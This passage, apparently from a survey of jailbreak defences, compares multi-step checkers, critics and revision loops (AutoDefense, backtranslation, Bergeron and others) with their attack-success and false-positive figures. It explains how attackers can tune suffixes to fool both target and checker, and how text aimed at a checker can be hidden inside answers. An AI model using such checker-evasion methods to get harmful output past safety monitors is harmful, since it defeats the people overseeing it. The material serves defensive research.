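RLM-JB splits up the text it inspects, but a defence can also keep the text whole and split the judgement into steps. Deciding whether an answer is harmful involves working out its purpose, what request it responds to and whether a rule forbids it. A weak model that has to do all of this from one prompt may skip a step or lose track of its instructions. If so, it should judge better when separate model calls each handle one step.

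Christiano wanted to use decomposition to keep any single agent from seeing the whole attack. In this approach, every agent may read the whole text, but the benefit should come from giving each one a simpler job.

### How AutoDefense works

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, built a system on this idea that checks each answer before the user receives it. It reads only the answer. The user's message may contain a jailbreak that would mislead the checker as well as the target, whereas an attacker can influence the answer only indirectly. The check has three steps:

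1. Analyse the intention behind the answer.
2. Infer what request could have produced it, leaving out any jailbreak. Jailbreak text usually consists of instructions to the model, so the answer's content still points to the plain request. The hope is that a harmful request in plain words will trigger the checking model's own safety training.
3. Judge from the first two results whether the answer is acceptable.

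The user receives the original answer if it passes and a fixed refusal if it does not.

Zeng and colleagues tested three versions of AutoDefense. In the first, one agent follows a single prompt to do all three steps in order. In the second, an analyser does the first two steps and a judge does the third. In the third, each step has its own agent. The two- and three-agent versions also have a coordinator, which passes messages between agents and prompts each in turn with a short reminder of its role. Each agent sees its own detailed instructions and the earlier messages, including the analysis from previous steps, but not the other agents' instructions.

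### What the steps added and what the agents added

The main experiment attacked GPT-3.5 with 390 harmful questions and collected five answers to each. Every question came with the same attack, a fixed set of instructions on how to word the reply that anyone could paste into a chat window. The grader first searched the answers for refusal phrases, and GPT-4 then scored the rest. AutoDefense ran on LLaMA-2-13B, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5.

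| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.74% |
| Simple self-check of the answer | 43.64% |
| Safety reminder | 22.31% |
| Llama Guard, reading request and answer | 21.28% |
| AutoDefense, one agent | 9.44% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | 7.95% |

One agent following the steps achieved 97% of the total reduction in harmful answers, and splitting the steps among three agents prevented about 29 more harmful answers out of 1,950. The steps may not explain all of the large gap between the self-check and the one-agent version, because AutoDefense also supplies OpenAI's content policy and a worked example.

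The three-agent version let through about one in seven of the harmful answers that reached it. That is higher than the final rate of 7.95% because the undefended target gave a harmful answer only 55.74% of the time.

In two further tests, three agents did little or no better than one. A role-play attack on Vicuna-13B succeeded 64.87% of the time without a defence. All three versions cut that rate to between 5.2% and 5.5%, and the one-agent version was marginally the best. With Mixtral 8x7B as the target, the rate was 10.31% with one agent and 9.84% with three, a difference smaller than the reported variation of 1.48 points in the one-agent result. The three-agent result varied by only 0.39 points, so splitting the check may make the verdicts more consistent even where it does not make them better.

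### Nine models in the role of checker

Zeng and colleagues also ran the main experiment with nine different models doing the checking. They measured false positives on 1,000 harmless answers from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies.

| Checking model | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False positives, one agent | False positives, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
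| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

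Going from one agent to three lowered attack success for four models and raised it for five. Only LLaMA-2-13B, the model in the headline result, and Vicuna-33B improved on both error rates. For the other seven, one error rate fell and the other rose.

Some of these tradeoffs look worthwhile. Splitting the check cut Mixtral's false positives by four fifths and let through only about one more attack in a hundred. Vicuna-7B had been refusing more than a third of harmless answers, which made it almost unusable as a checker. Splitting fixed this but raised attack success by nine percentage points. With LLaMA-2-70B, splitting halved attack success but quadrupled refusals of harmless answers.

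The paper's overall accuracy score rose for six of the nine models, but harmless answers make up about 72% of that score, so a checker can raise it by becoming more lenient.

All three 7B models in the table traded one kind of error for another, and not all in the same direction. This suggests that splitting doesn't mainly help weak models follow instructions, since the smallest models would then have gained the most. The direction of the trade depended more on model family than on size. The two LLaMA-2 models that made a trade became stricter, while GPT-3.5 and the Mistral and Vicuna family models that made one became more lenient. Zeng and colleagues attribute LLaMA-2's low attack success to its stronger safety training. A longer analysis may bring out the tendencies a model already has.

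One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. A user asked which stocks to buy, and GPT-3.5 named five well-known companies. A single LLaMA-2-13B agent wrote a short analysis and let the answer through, but three agents wrote a much longer one, decided that giving investment advice without a licence is illegal, and blocked the answer. This counts as a success in the experiment because the question belongs to the harmful set, but many users would call it a false positive.

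Another possible explanation for the effect of splitting is that separate agents make the model do all of the reasoning. On one H100 graphics processor, a check took 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. According to Zeng and colleagues, the one-agent version is faster because it tends to skip steps, and all versions would take about as long if the model wrote out the full analysis. A developer could also try to get the full analysis with a stricter single prompt.

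A four-agent version added Llama Guard to reduce the false positives of LLaMA-2-7B. Llama Guard works better when given both the request and the answer, so AutoDefense gave it the requests inferred in the second step. The judge then took Llama Guard's result into account. False positives fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, but the attack success rate rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. Compared with a single LLaMA-2-7B agent, the four-agent version had fewer false positives at almost the same attack success rate. This improvement came from adding a specially trained model as well as from dividing the work.

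### What a false positive rate means in use

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and uses the three-agent version with LLaMA-2-13B. At a false positive rate of 6.76%, it would refuse about 67,500 of the 999,000 harmless requests. If the attacks worked as well as in the experiment, about 557 would succeed without the defence and about 80 with it. The service would refuse roughly 140 harmless requests for every harmful answer it stopped.

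With Mixtral as the checker, about 4,400 harmless requests would be refused and about 128 attacks would succeed. Most services would probably prefer this, although Mixtral has the higher attack success rate. Because attacks are rare, a small change in the false positive rate affects far more users than a similar change in the attack success rate. The actual numbers would depend on the service, since Alpaca's simple instructions are easier to recognise as harmless than many real requests.

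### More refusal or better discrimination

A defence can reduce attack success by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble*, call the first effect safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination.

They measured both by asking a model whether it would answer or refuse a request, and reading off the probability it gave to refusing. Let *p*(*x*) be this probability for request *x* without a defence and *p*′(*x*) the probability with one. The mean shift is the average of

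*p*′(*x*) − *p*(*x*),

calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. A second measure compares the whole distribution of refusal probabilities for harmful requests with the distribution for harmless ones, and records whether the defence moves the two further apart.

For example, suppose a model's average refusal probability is 50% for harmful requests and 10% for harmless ones. A defence that raises these to 70% and 30% makes the model more cautious, but the gap is still 40 points. If the defence instead changes them to 70% and 5%, the gap grows to 65 points and the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

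Safety reminders and additional safety training mostly produced a shift. Rewriting the request, for instance by first extracting its intention, mostly improved discrimination. Random changes to the input had little effect of either kind. Most of these experiments used models that read images as well as text, but the text-only LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The measure is only a rough guide to behaviour. Across defences, its rank correlation with the models' actual refusal rate on harmful requests was 0.59, and models tended to be more cautious when asked whether they would answer than when answering.

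Long and colleagues left out external checkers such as AutoDefense, but the distinction helps interpret the table of nine models. LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-33B got better at discriminating, since both of their error rates fell. For the other seven, the two rates alone don't show whether discrimination changed or the models only became more or less willing to refuse. Comparing both versions at the same false positive rate would settle this, but AutoDefense's judge gives only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust.

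### Stating the intention before answering

The first step of AutoDefense comes from an earlier defence by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), described in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. Their method uses the target model itself instead of a separate checker. The model first states the essential intention of the user's message, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. In a second call, it answers the message with this analysis in the conversation and an instruction to follow safety policy. The model reads the whole jailbreak in both calls, so the method relies on it recognising the harmful request inside.

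Intention analysis reduced the average attack success rate from about 51% to 2.4% across eight models and up to five attacks. A safety reminder reduced it to about 22% in the same tests. Most of the difference between the two methods came from models with weak safety training. On MPT-30B, the success rate was 51% with the reminder and 8% with intention analysis, while on Llama 3 8B it was below 0.2% with either. For all but one of the attack sets, the grader only searched for refusal phrases.

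Zhang and colleagues' results for helpfulness are mixed, although they describe the method as preserving it. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers, the share of comparisons won fell for six of the eight models. The largest drop was from 78.8% to 69.6%, on Llama 3 8B. The extra call also increased the average time per request on Vicuna-7B from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds.

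The second stage is a kind of safety reminder, so these results do not show how much the intention step contributes. Long and colleagues tested similar components separately and together. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. MOSSBench, the second benchmark, contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
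|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Intention step | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Both | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

The intention step barely increased refusals by itself, even though it had improved discrimination when the researchers measured probabilities. Adding it to a reminder tripled the share of harmful requests refused on the first benchmark, without increasing refusals of harmless ones. On the second, the combination also led the model to refuse many more harmless requests. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B gained less from adding the intention step, going from 18% to 27% on the first benchmark and from 47% to 49% on the second. A plausible explanation is that the intention step makes the harm easier to detect, but the model still needs an instruction to act on it. These results are only indirect evidence about Zhang and colleagues'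 method, since Long and colleagues' intention prompt did not mention safety and much of the harmful content was in images.

SENTINEL, a more recent defence from *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extracts the intention without asking a model to describe it. It compares the user's message with the target's answer while the target is still writing it. An answer to a jailbreak tends to follow the attacker's real aim, so the parts of the message that match the answer in meaning probably contain the real request. SENTINEL discards most of the rest and uses the target's internal signals to measure how strongly the remaining text resembles requests that the target refuses. If the resemblance is too strong, SENTINEL stops the answer.

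Attack success stayed below 5% on Mistral-7B and close to 3% on Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 97.5% of ordinary requests should pass. Their approach avoids AutoDefense's original problem, since no model has to follow complicated instructions, but it requires access to the target's internal signals.

### Asking the target the inferred question

Backtranslation uses AutoDefense's second step but replaces the judge. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, assume that the target would refuse a harmful request in plain words, and that the jailbreak works by disguising it. The defence has the following steps:

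1. The target answers the user's message. If it refuses, the process ends.
2. Another model, which can be small, reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it, choosing the most harmful if several are possible.
3. The target receives the guessed request as if a user had sent it.
4. If the target refuses the guessed request, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise, the user receives the original answer.

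Backtranslation doesn't require any model to classify text as harmful, and a comparison with Vicuna-13B as the target suggests that this helps. Optimised suffixes succeeded 92% of the time with no defence, 70% when Vicuna rated the harmfulness of its own answers, and 2% with backtranslation, which also used Vicuna to guess the request. For PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the rates were 92%, 68% and 6%, in the same order.

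The same model could therefore refuse a plain request much more reliably than it could judge an answer. This is good evidence that dividing the task can help a weak model, as long as the model already does each piece well. But the test used only 50 harmful requests, and it counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm. Wang, Bai and colleagues also say that the rating method would need more careful prompting to work properly on Vicuna.

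Backtranslation can refuse a harmless request if the guess is wrong. To prevent this, the system checks whether the guessed request *S* could plausibly have led to the original answer. It takes the first *N* tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer and calculates

*l* = (1/*N*) × [log *P*(*O*₁ | *S*) + … + log *P*(*O*ₙ | *S*, *O*₁ … *O*ₙ₋₁)],

where *n* = *N* and *P* is the probability that the target gives to each token. If *l* is too low, the system ignores the guess and returns the original answer. The main experiments set the limit at −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

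Removing this filter left attack success under PAIR unchanged at 6% but lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions from 6.34 to 6.11 out of 10. With no defence, quality was 6.80. A stricter limit of −1 raised quality only to 6.40 and raised attack success to 10%. The choice of guessing model mattered little, as attack success stayed between 2% and 8% across three attacks with GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B or Vicuna-13B.

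The full process roughly doubled the time to answer a harmless question, from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Most of the extra time went on generating a second answer that the user would not see. Stopping that answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced the total to 50 seconds and raised the success rate of optimised suffixes only from 2% to 4%.

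Backtranslation fails if the target model would answer the plain request anyway, or if the guessing model cannot read the answer, for example because it is in code. It was also less effective against persuasive rephrasing, whose success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 92% to 30%.

### Separating the request from its wrapper

RePD looks for a hidden request in the user's message rather than checking the model's answer. Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, observe that many jailbreaks put a harmful question inside a reusable wrapper, such as a role-play story or an encoding. RePD searches a database for the known wrapper most similar to the user's message and builds an example showing how to separate that wrapper from a question. The model then has to do the same with the user's message and state the question before answering it.

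In the basic version, one model does all of this in a single call, while RePD-M uses one agent to extract the question and a second to answer it. RePD-M is closer to Christiano's idea than AutoDefense is, because the agent that answers should no longer be exposed to the wrapper.

It also directly compares one agent with two, and the result was more favourable than AutoDefense's. Across six LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models, attack success averaged 14% with one agent and about 3% with two, and it fell on every model. False positives fell on five of the six and stayed the same on the other, so the improvement did not come just from refusing more often. The second agent roughly doubled the running time.

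The size of the gain is doubtful, however, because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. According to the text, the two-agent version was 24.3% better on attack success, but the table implies a reduction of about three quarters. For a test of the database, the text also describes a drop in false positives when an example was retrieved, but in the table they rose on three models and fell on one.

The test on harmless requests was also easy for this method, because it used 200 one-sentence questions written by ChatGPT, with no wrapper to remove. A real request may include a long document, a draft or several conditions. An agent that receives only an extracted question may then miss information it needs, as sometimes happened in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment.

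Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, in *BreakFun*, tested whether separating the request helps when one model does every step in a single prompt. Their prompt deconstruction guardrail reads the user's message before the target model does. It first copies out all the ordinary language, leaving out any code or formatting. It then reasons about the copied text and flags the whole message if any part of that text asks for something harmful.

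The comparison used the same three models with a plain safety prompt. On 100 harmful requests disguised by one attack, splitting the check into steps raised detection from 70% to 100% with Gemma3 12B, from 50% to 91% with Ministral 8B and from 62% to 87% with Qwen3 8B. Llama Guard 4 detected 63%. Only the prompt changed, so these gains did not require separate agents.

It is less clear whether the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the three-step prompt, they wrongly flagged between 3% and 12% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas did not report the same rate for the plain prompt. They designed the guardrail specifically against the attack they tested and do not claim that it works against others.

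### Checking the message and then the answer

SafeBehavior combines several of these steps and uses the later ones only when it needs them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, divide the process into three stages:

1. The model summarises the intention of the user's message and refuses immediately if it is clearly harmful.
2. If the message passes, the model writes an answer, analyses it and gives it a risk score from 0 to 1. With the default settings, the user receives an answer scoring below 0.3 and a refusal if the score is above 0.7.
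3. For scores in between, the model rewrites the answer to remove the risky parts.

The second stage works as a checker, and the third uses the analysis in the way a critic's comments would be used.

Zhao and colleagues tested each stage alone and in pairs against five attacks. Average attack success was 6% with only the first stage, 3% with only the second and 10% with only the third. With the first two together, the average rounded to zero, possibly because they read different texts and so complement each other. On one attack, the first stage let through 20% of attempts and the second 6%, but no attempt got past both.

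Once the first two stages were in place, almost no successful attacks remained for rewriting to prevent. Its main purpose is to keep useful answers that the system would otherwise refuse to give, so its value should appear in the false positive rate. Zhao and colleagues did not report that rate for each stage. The full system had no false positives on either model tested, but many of the defences it was compared with also had none, so the harmless requests may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

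The paper also reports that the results hardly depend on the threshold. This may be partly because the scoring prompt allows only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Any lower threshold between 0.25 and 0.5, with the upper one set to match, gives the same decisions.

SafeBehavior was the fastest defence on two of the attacks because its first stage stopped most attempts. Harmless requests don't get this speedup because they always have to pass through the first two stages. Zhao and colleagues did not test using one prompt to ask for the same analysis in order, so their experiment supports checking both the message and the answer, but it doesn't support using separate calls to do it.

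## Using a second model to check or criticise answers

A feedback system can be simpler than the multi-step checks in AutoDefense or SafeBehavior. It can ask a second model only whether a message or an answer is harmful, then act on the reply. The usual argument for this design is that recognising harm is easier than resisting a prompt written to produce it. If so, a separate call should catch many of the attacks that the target model fails to refuse, even when the same model is used for both calls.

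### Recognising a jailbreak and still obeying it

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, compared how often models recognise jailbreaks with how often they resist them. They gave models the same jailbreaks as messages to answer and as text to classify. Llama 3.1 8B recognised every harmful request disguised by the DeepInception attack but resisted only 34% of them. Qwen2.5 7B recognised 84% of 500 requests disguised by another attack and resisted 8%.

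Competing objectives probably explain part of the gap. A checker is told to look for harm, so following its instructions does not conflict with safety. The attacker also wrote the text to get an answer, so the text may have no particular effect on the checker's verdict.

*JBShield* (2025), which describes a defence based on internal signals, reports that a model that complies with a jailbreak still registers the harmful meaning of the request, but the jailbreak also activates a separate signal that leads the model to comply. The model therefore has the information it needs to refuse but doesn't act on it.

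### What the feedback model reads

When a checker wrongly flags an answer, the user doesn't receive it, whereas after a critic's false alarm the target model can still write a useful reply. However, the protection a critic provides depends on the target's new answer being safe.

Either kind of feedback model can read the user's message, the target's answer, or both. Reading only the message takes the least compute, because the system can stop an attack before the target writes anything, but it exposes the feedback model to the attacker's text. Reading only the answer, as AutoDefense does, hides that text from the feedback model, but the target may write long answers that the system then discards. Reading both gives the feedback model the most context, but it takes the most compute and also exposes the model to the attacker's text.

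Wang and colleagues tested three specially trained checkers in two positions, with Llama 3 8B as the target. In the first, the checker read only the request, before the target answered. In the second, it read both the request and the answer. The table gives the average attack success rate across the survey's seven single-message attacks. Without a checker, the average was 14.2%.

| Checker | Request only | Request and answer |
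|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13.1% | 12.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Waiting for the answer reduced false positives for all three checkers but did not make these systems clearly safer. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, WildGuard blocked more than 10% of them when it read only the request and less than 5% when it also read the answer. For example, a request that mentions a weapon may look suspicious on its own, but the answer may be a harmless history lesson.

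Checking the answer also adds more delay than checking the request, because the checker has to wait for the target to finish. A request check can even save time during an attack, since the target never starts. SelfDefend, another system in the survey, avoids most of the wait by running its check alongside the target.

A second measure in the survey, the share of attacks that pass the checker, does not compare the two positions fairly. In the earlier position, it counts every attack that the checker lets through, including those that the target then refuses. In the later position, it equals the attack success rate for every attack, so it already gives the checker credit for the target's refusals. This difference makes the case for the later position appear much stronger on this measure, with WildGuard's average across all nine attacks falling from 35.2% to 15.8%.

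### A prompted checker against optimised suffixes

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested whether an ordinary model can do this with only a prompt. They told the model to act as a security officer and reply only "safe" or "unsafe". They attacked Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2 with 100 harmful requests followed by a suffix optimised against each target.

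Vicuna answered 4% of the requests without a suffix and 95% with one. Adding a prompted checker cut the rate to about 0%. When the checker was a second copy of Vicuna, the rate was 0% if it read only the request or only the answer, and 3% if it read both. The results were similar for the other targets and with Llama-2, Llama-3 or GPT-4 as the checker.

Commercial moderation services did much worse. With Vicuna as the target, 86% of attacks still succeeded when OpenAI's service checked the answers, 60% with Perspective and 56% with Azure. With Llama Guard 2, which read both the request and the answer, 83% succeeded. Brown and colleagues suggest that its special training made it more likely than Llama-3, the model it came from, to misjudge unnatural text.

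The 83% figure is doubtful, however, because the appendix gives Llama Guard 2 an F1 score of 83.6 in the same setting. F1 reflects both missed harm and false alarms, and a score that high means the checker missed at most 28% of harmful cases. The similarity of the two numbers suggests a copying error.

The table below shows how often each checker flagged a request as unsafe when it read only the request. For the first results column, the paper gives F1 scores, which can be converted to these shares because that set contained only harmful requests. The starting string is the meaningless text where the search for a suffix begins.

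| Checker | Harmful, optimised suffix | Harmless | Harmless, starting string | Harmless, optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 100% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Perspective | 83% | 1% | 19% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Azure | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

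The prompted checkers caught nearly every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless requests. But the harmless requests, on subjects such as brewing coffee and playing the ukulele, were easy to recognise as harmless, and the harmful ones had obvious aims. The experiment gives little evidence of how well the checkers would handle less clear-cut requests.

The checkers may also catch some suffix attacks because they recognise gibberish. Vicuna flagged 91% of harmless requests that ended in the starting string, and three of the four prompted checkers flagged every harmless request with an optimised suffix. These false alarms hardly matter to ordinary users, who don't type such strings, but reacting to strange text doesn't help a checker catch a jailbreak written in normal prose. The prompted checkers did flag every harmful request without a suffix, so they could recognise plainly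 stated harm.

Some of the figures for the commercial services are hard to believe. Azure supposedly flagged 3% of harmful requests with a suffix and 100% of harmless ones, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

### Checking answers to other kinds of jailbreak

Ding and colleagues tested a similar defence, in which the target model judges its own finished answer, against seven attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 74% to 25% for Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 29% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 57% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. They graded attack success by searching for refusal phrases.

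The results for suffixes agreed with those of Brown and colleagues: at most 8% of these attacks succeeded on any of the three models. An attack that presents the request as a programming task was much harder to stop, and still succeeded 86% of the time on Gemma, 82% on Qwen and 26% on Llama. Mismatched generalisation can therefore affect the checker as well as the target, since a model may not recognise harm in an unfamiliar format.

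Llama was better protected, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 88% to 77% when it checked its own answers, presumably because it blocked some correct solutions.

The separate call may not be necessary. SAGE, the defence that Ding and colleagues propose, instructs the target model to assess a request and then respond to it within the same call. It reduced average attack success to between 1% and 5% on the three models. Much of the benefit may come from making the model consider whether a request is harmful, either in the same call or in a separate one.

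### One suffix against both models

An attacker who knows about the checker can search for a suffix that makes the target comply and the checker output "safe". Brown and colleagues report that finding each suffix took about four hours of computing time.

When Vicuna was both target and checker, and the checker read only the request, attacks succeeded 57% of the time if the suffix was tuned against both models and about 0% if it was tuned against the target alone. The checker still helped against the joint attack, since 95% of attacks had succeeded without a checker. Part of this protection came from the difficulty of tuning one suffix against two models. The joint suffix drew harmful answers from the target only 81% of the time, before the checker blocked some of them.

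The checker gave more protection when it also read the answer. The joint suffix then succeeded 21% of the time with Vicuna as the checker and 10% with GPT-4. The researchers appear to have tuned the suffix on Vicuna and reused it on GPT-4, so the lower rate shows only that the attack transferred poorly. An attack tuned against GPT-4 might succeed more often. When Llama-2 checked requests to another copy of itself, the checker caught nothing, and 27% of attacks succeeded, compared with 45% for the original suffix with no checker.

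An attacker can also reach a checker that reads only the answer. In another test, the target model's answers contained text aimed at the checker. Vicuna, as the checker, caught none of the harmful answers, and 67% of attacks succeeded. When Vicuna could also read the request, 21% succeeded.

These results limit the argument that recognising harm is easier than resisting a jailbreak, which held when the attack targeted only the model that answers. During one version of the joint search, the checker was easier to attack than the answering model, although the checker's failure rate soon levelled off at about 25%. The researchers describe their attacks as baselines, not as the strongest possible, and later researchers have attacked pipelines in stages.

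Ordinary prompt injections had less effect when Wang and colleagues tried 203 of them on several language-model checkers. None of the checkers abandoned its safety task to follow the injected instructions, but they recognised only a modest share of the injections as attacks.

### Critics that warn the target

Bergeron, a system described by Pisano, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bergeron*, uses the second model as a critic both before and after the target answers:

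1. The critic reads the user's message and writes a short explanation of anything suspicious in it.
2. If the critic judges the message to be an attack, the system adds the explanation to it as a warning from the target's "conscience". Otherwise the message stays unchanged.
3. The target writes an answer.
4. The critic examines the answer.
5. If the critic finds harmful content, the target rewrites the answer using the critic's comments. If not, the user receives the original.

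The reasoning behind the warning is that models become less likely to give harmful details after they have written a disclaimer. Let *G* be the event that the next token is unsafe, *D* the presence of a disclaimer and *C* the rest of the conversation. Pisano and colleagues expect that

*P*(*G* | *D*, *C*) < *P*(*G* | *C*).

A jailbreak makes the target model less likely to begin with a disclaimer, so the critic supplies one. A warning about the specific attack should work better than a general safety reminder because it points the target to the harmful part of the message.

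The researchers wrote or collected 96 attacks in 15 styles and paired them with 96 harmless prompts that used the same techniques for ordinary purposes, such as planning a birthday party. They also tested the critic on 285 exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Two team members graded the answers to the attacks by hand. In the table, the same model serves as both target and critic.

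| Model | Attack success, no critic | Attack success, with critic | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% | 95% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 83% | 21% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 7% | 97% | 85% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 29.5% | 79% | 7% | 4% |

Checking the answers as well as the messages caught an additional 25% of the attacks. In another test with GPT-3.5 as the target, a Llama 2 critic reduced attack success to 3% and a Mistral critic to 16%. Llama 2's result is less impressive because it flagged almost everything, including 95% of the exam questions.

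A false alarm from a critic usually does less harm than one from a checker. GPT-4 still gave a clear answer to nearly all the exam questions that it had flagged, whereas a checker with the same 13% false positive rate would have refused them. However, Pisano and colleagues did not grade those answers, so the warnings could have made them less accurate. Sometimes a target model, usually a smaller one, only acknowledged the warning and did not answer the question.

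Mistral flagged 79% of attacks but gave safe answers to only 70.5%, so some of the attacks it flagged still got unsafe answers. A checker would have blocked those answers. GPT-3.5 flagged 83% of attacks but answered safely in 94% of cases, because the target model sometimes refused attacks that the critic had not flagged.

Bergeron calls the critic twice for every request. Excluding Llama 2, it called the target an average of 1.25 times per attack and 1.02 times per harmless prompt. The researchers estimate that a Mistral critic adds about 10% to GPT-3.5's computation on harmless prompts, assuming GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters.

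### Revising an answer until it passes

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, used a loop of feedback and revision to protect models with little safety training. After the target model writes an answer, a separately trained cost model scores its harmfulness. If the score is positive, the target writes a paragraph about what is wrong with the answer, then rewrites the answer using that feedback. The loop ends when the score is zero or below, or after a set number of rounds.

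Kim and colleagues found that weakly trained models often failed to identify a problem with an answer that followed the user's instructions. Their prompt therefore states that the conversation is harmful, and the system starts the feedback with the words "The problem with this response is that". Because the target does not have to recognise the harm itself, the experiment mainly tests whether a model can repair an answer once another model has identified it as harmful.

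The researchers used 619 jailbreaks and generated 2,623 answers from each model. The table gives attack success rates, with one round of revision in the last three rows.

| Defence | Starling-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| Safety reminder | 48.8% | 64.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Revision | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Revision, conversation quoted as code | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Revision, conversation quoted as JSON | 0.5% | 1.8% |

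Most remaining failures came from the rewriting step. To revise an answer, the target model had to reread the user's message, including the jailbreak. It could write correct feedback and then obey the jailbreak anyway, for example by opening with the enthusiastic phrase the attacker had demanded.

Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by quoting the user's message and the first answer as data, either in JSON (a standard text format for data) or as strings in program code. The target was then more likely to treat the jailbreak as material to work on. Jailbreak writers use the same effect when they hide a harmful request inside a translation or coding task. For Zephyr, one round with quoting worked as well as about four rounds without it. After ten rounds, Zephyr's rate was 1.4% without quoting and 0.1% with JSON.

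Quoting text does not reliably stop a model from obeying it, as the experiment with mock tool calls showed for models that grade answers. Kim and colleagues' attacks were meant to get a harmful first answer, not to control a revision step that quotes them. SafeBehavior could have the same weakness because its prompt for revising borderline answers also includes the user's message, although its earlier stages remove most attacks.

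### When the same model selects and grades

The cost model that chose which answers to revise also calculated the attack success rate. Any harmful answer it missed went to the user unrevised and was counted as safe.

The harmful answers that the cost model misses can outnumber those in the reported rate. On its own test set, the model classified 95.6% of answers correctly. If it recognised 95% of harmful answers and never flagged a harmless one, about 78% of Starling's first answers would have been harmful, not 74.1%. The missing 4% would have reached the user unrevised. Adding them to the reported 2.0% gives a true rate of at least 6%, which would still be a large improvement but is three times the published figure.

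Repeating the loop makes the bias worse, since the target gets another attempt whenever the cost model flags an answer. Some rewritten answers may pass because they are safe, and others because the cost model misjudges them. Rates of 0.1% after ten rounds mainly show that the loop can produce answers that pass the cost model's check. The researchers also limited answers to 128 tokens, which might have cut off harmful details that would appear later in a full answer.

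A simple checker would therefore have scored 0% on this measure by replacing every flagged answer with a fixed refusal, so the argument for revision depends on whether it produces more useful answers. A separate reward model rated Zephyr's safe answers as more helpful with one round of revision (5.44 against 5.01) but Starling's as less helpful (4.18 against 4.47). GPT-4 judged Starling's revised answers at least as good as Llama 2's in nearly 78% of comparisons, but human evaluators barely agreed with GPT-4 or with each other. All the prompts were jailbreaks, so the results do not show how revision affects ordinary users.

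### Interrupting an answer before it is finished

Newer defences can correct an answer while the target model is still writing it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) bases its method, Progressive Self-Reflection, on earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a jailbreak that gets past those tokens may meet little resistance afterwards.

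Their system pauses every 32 tokens, asks the model whether the text so far is "harmful" or "harmless", and compares the probabilities the model gives to these two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the system goes back to the last point that passed and generates a different continuation. The system resembles a checker because it produces no comments, but a failed check leads to a new attempt instead of an immediate refusal.

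Attack success fell from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. It fell from 89.7% to 5.6% on the base version of Llama, which has not had the same safety training. More frequent checks gave more protection but took longer, so Phan and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate how many checks each request needs.

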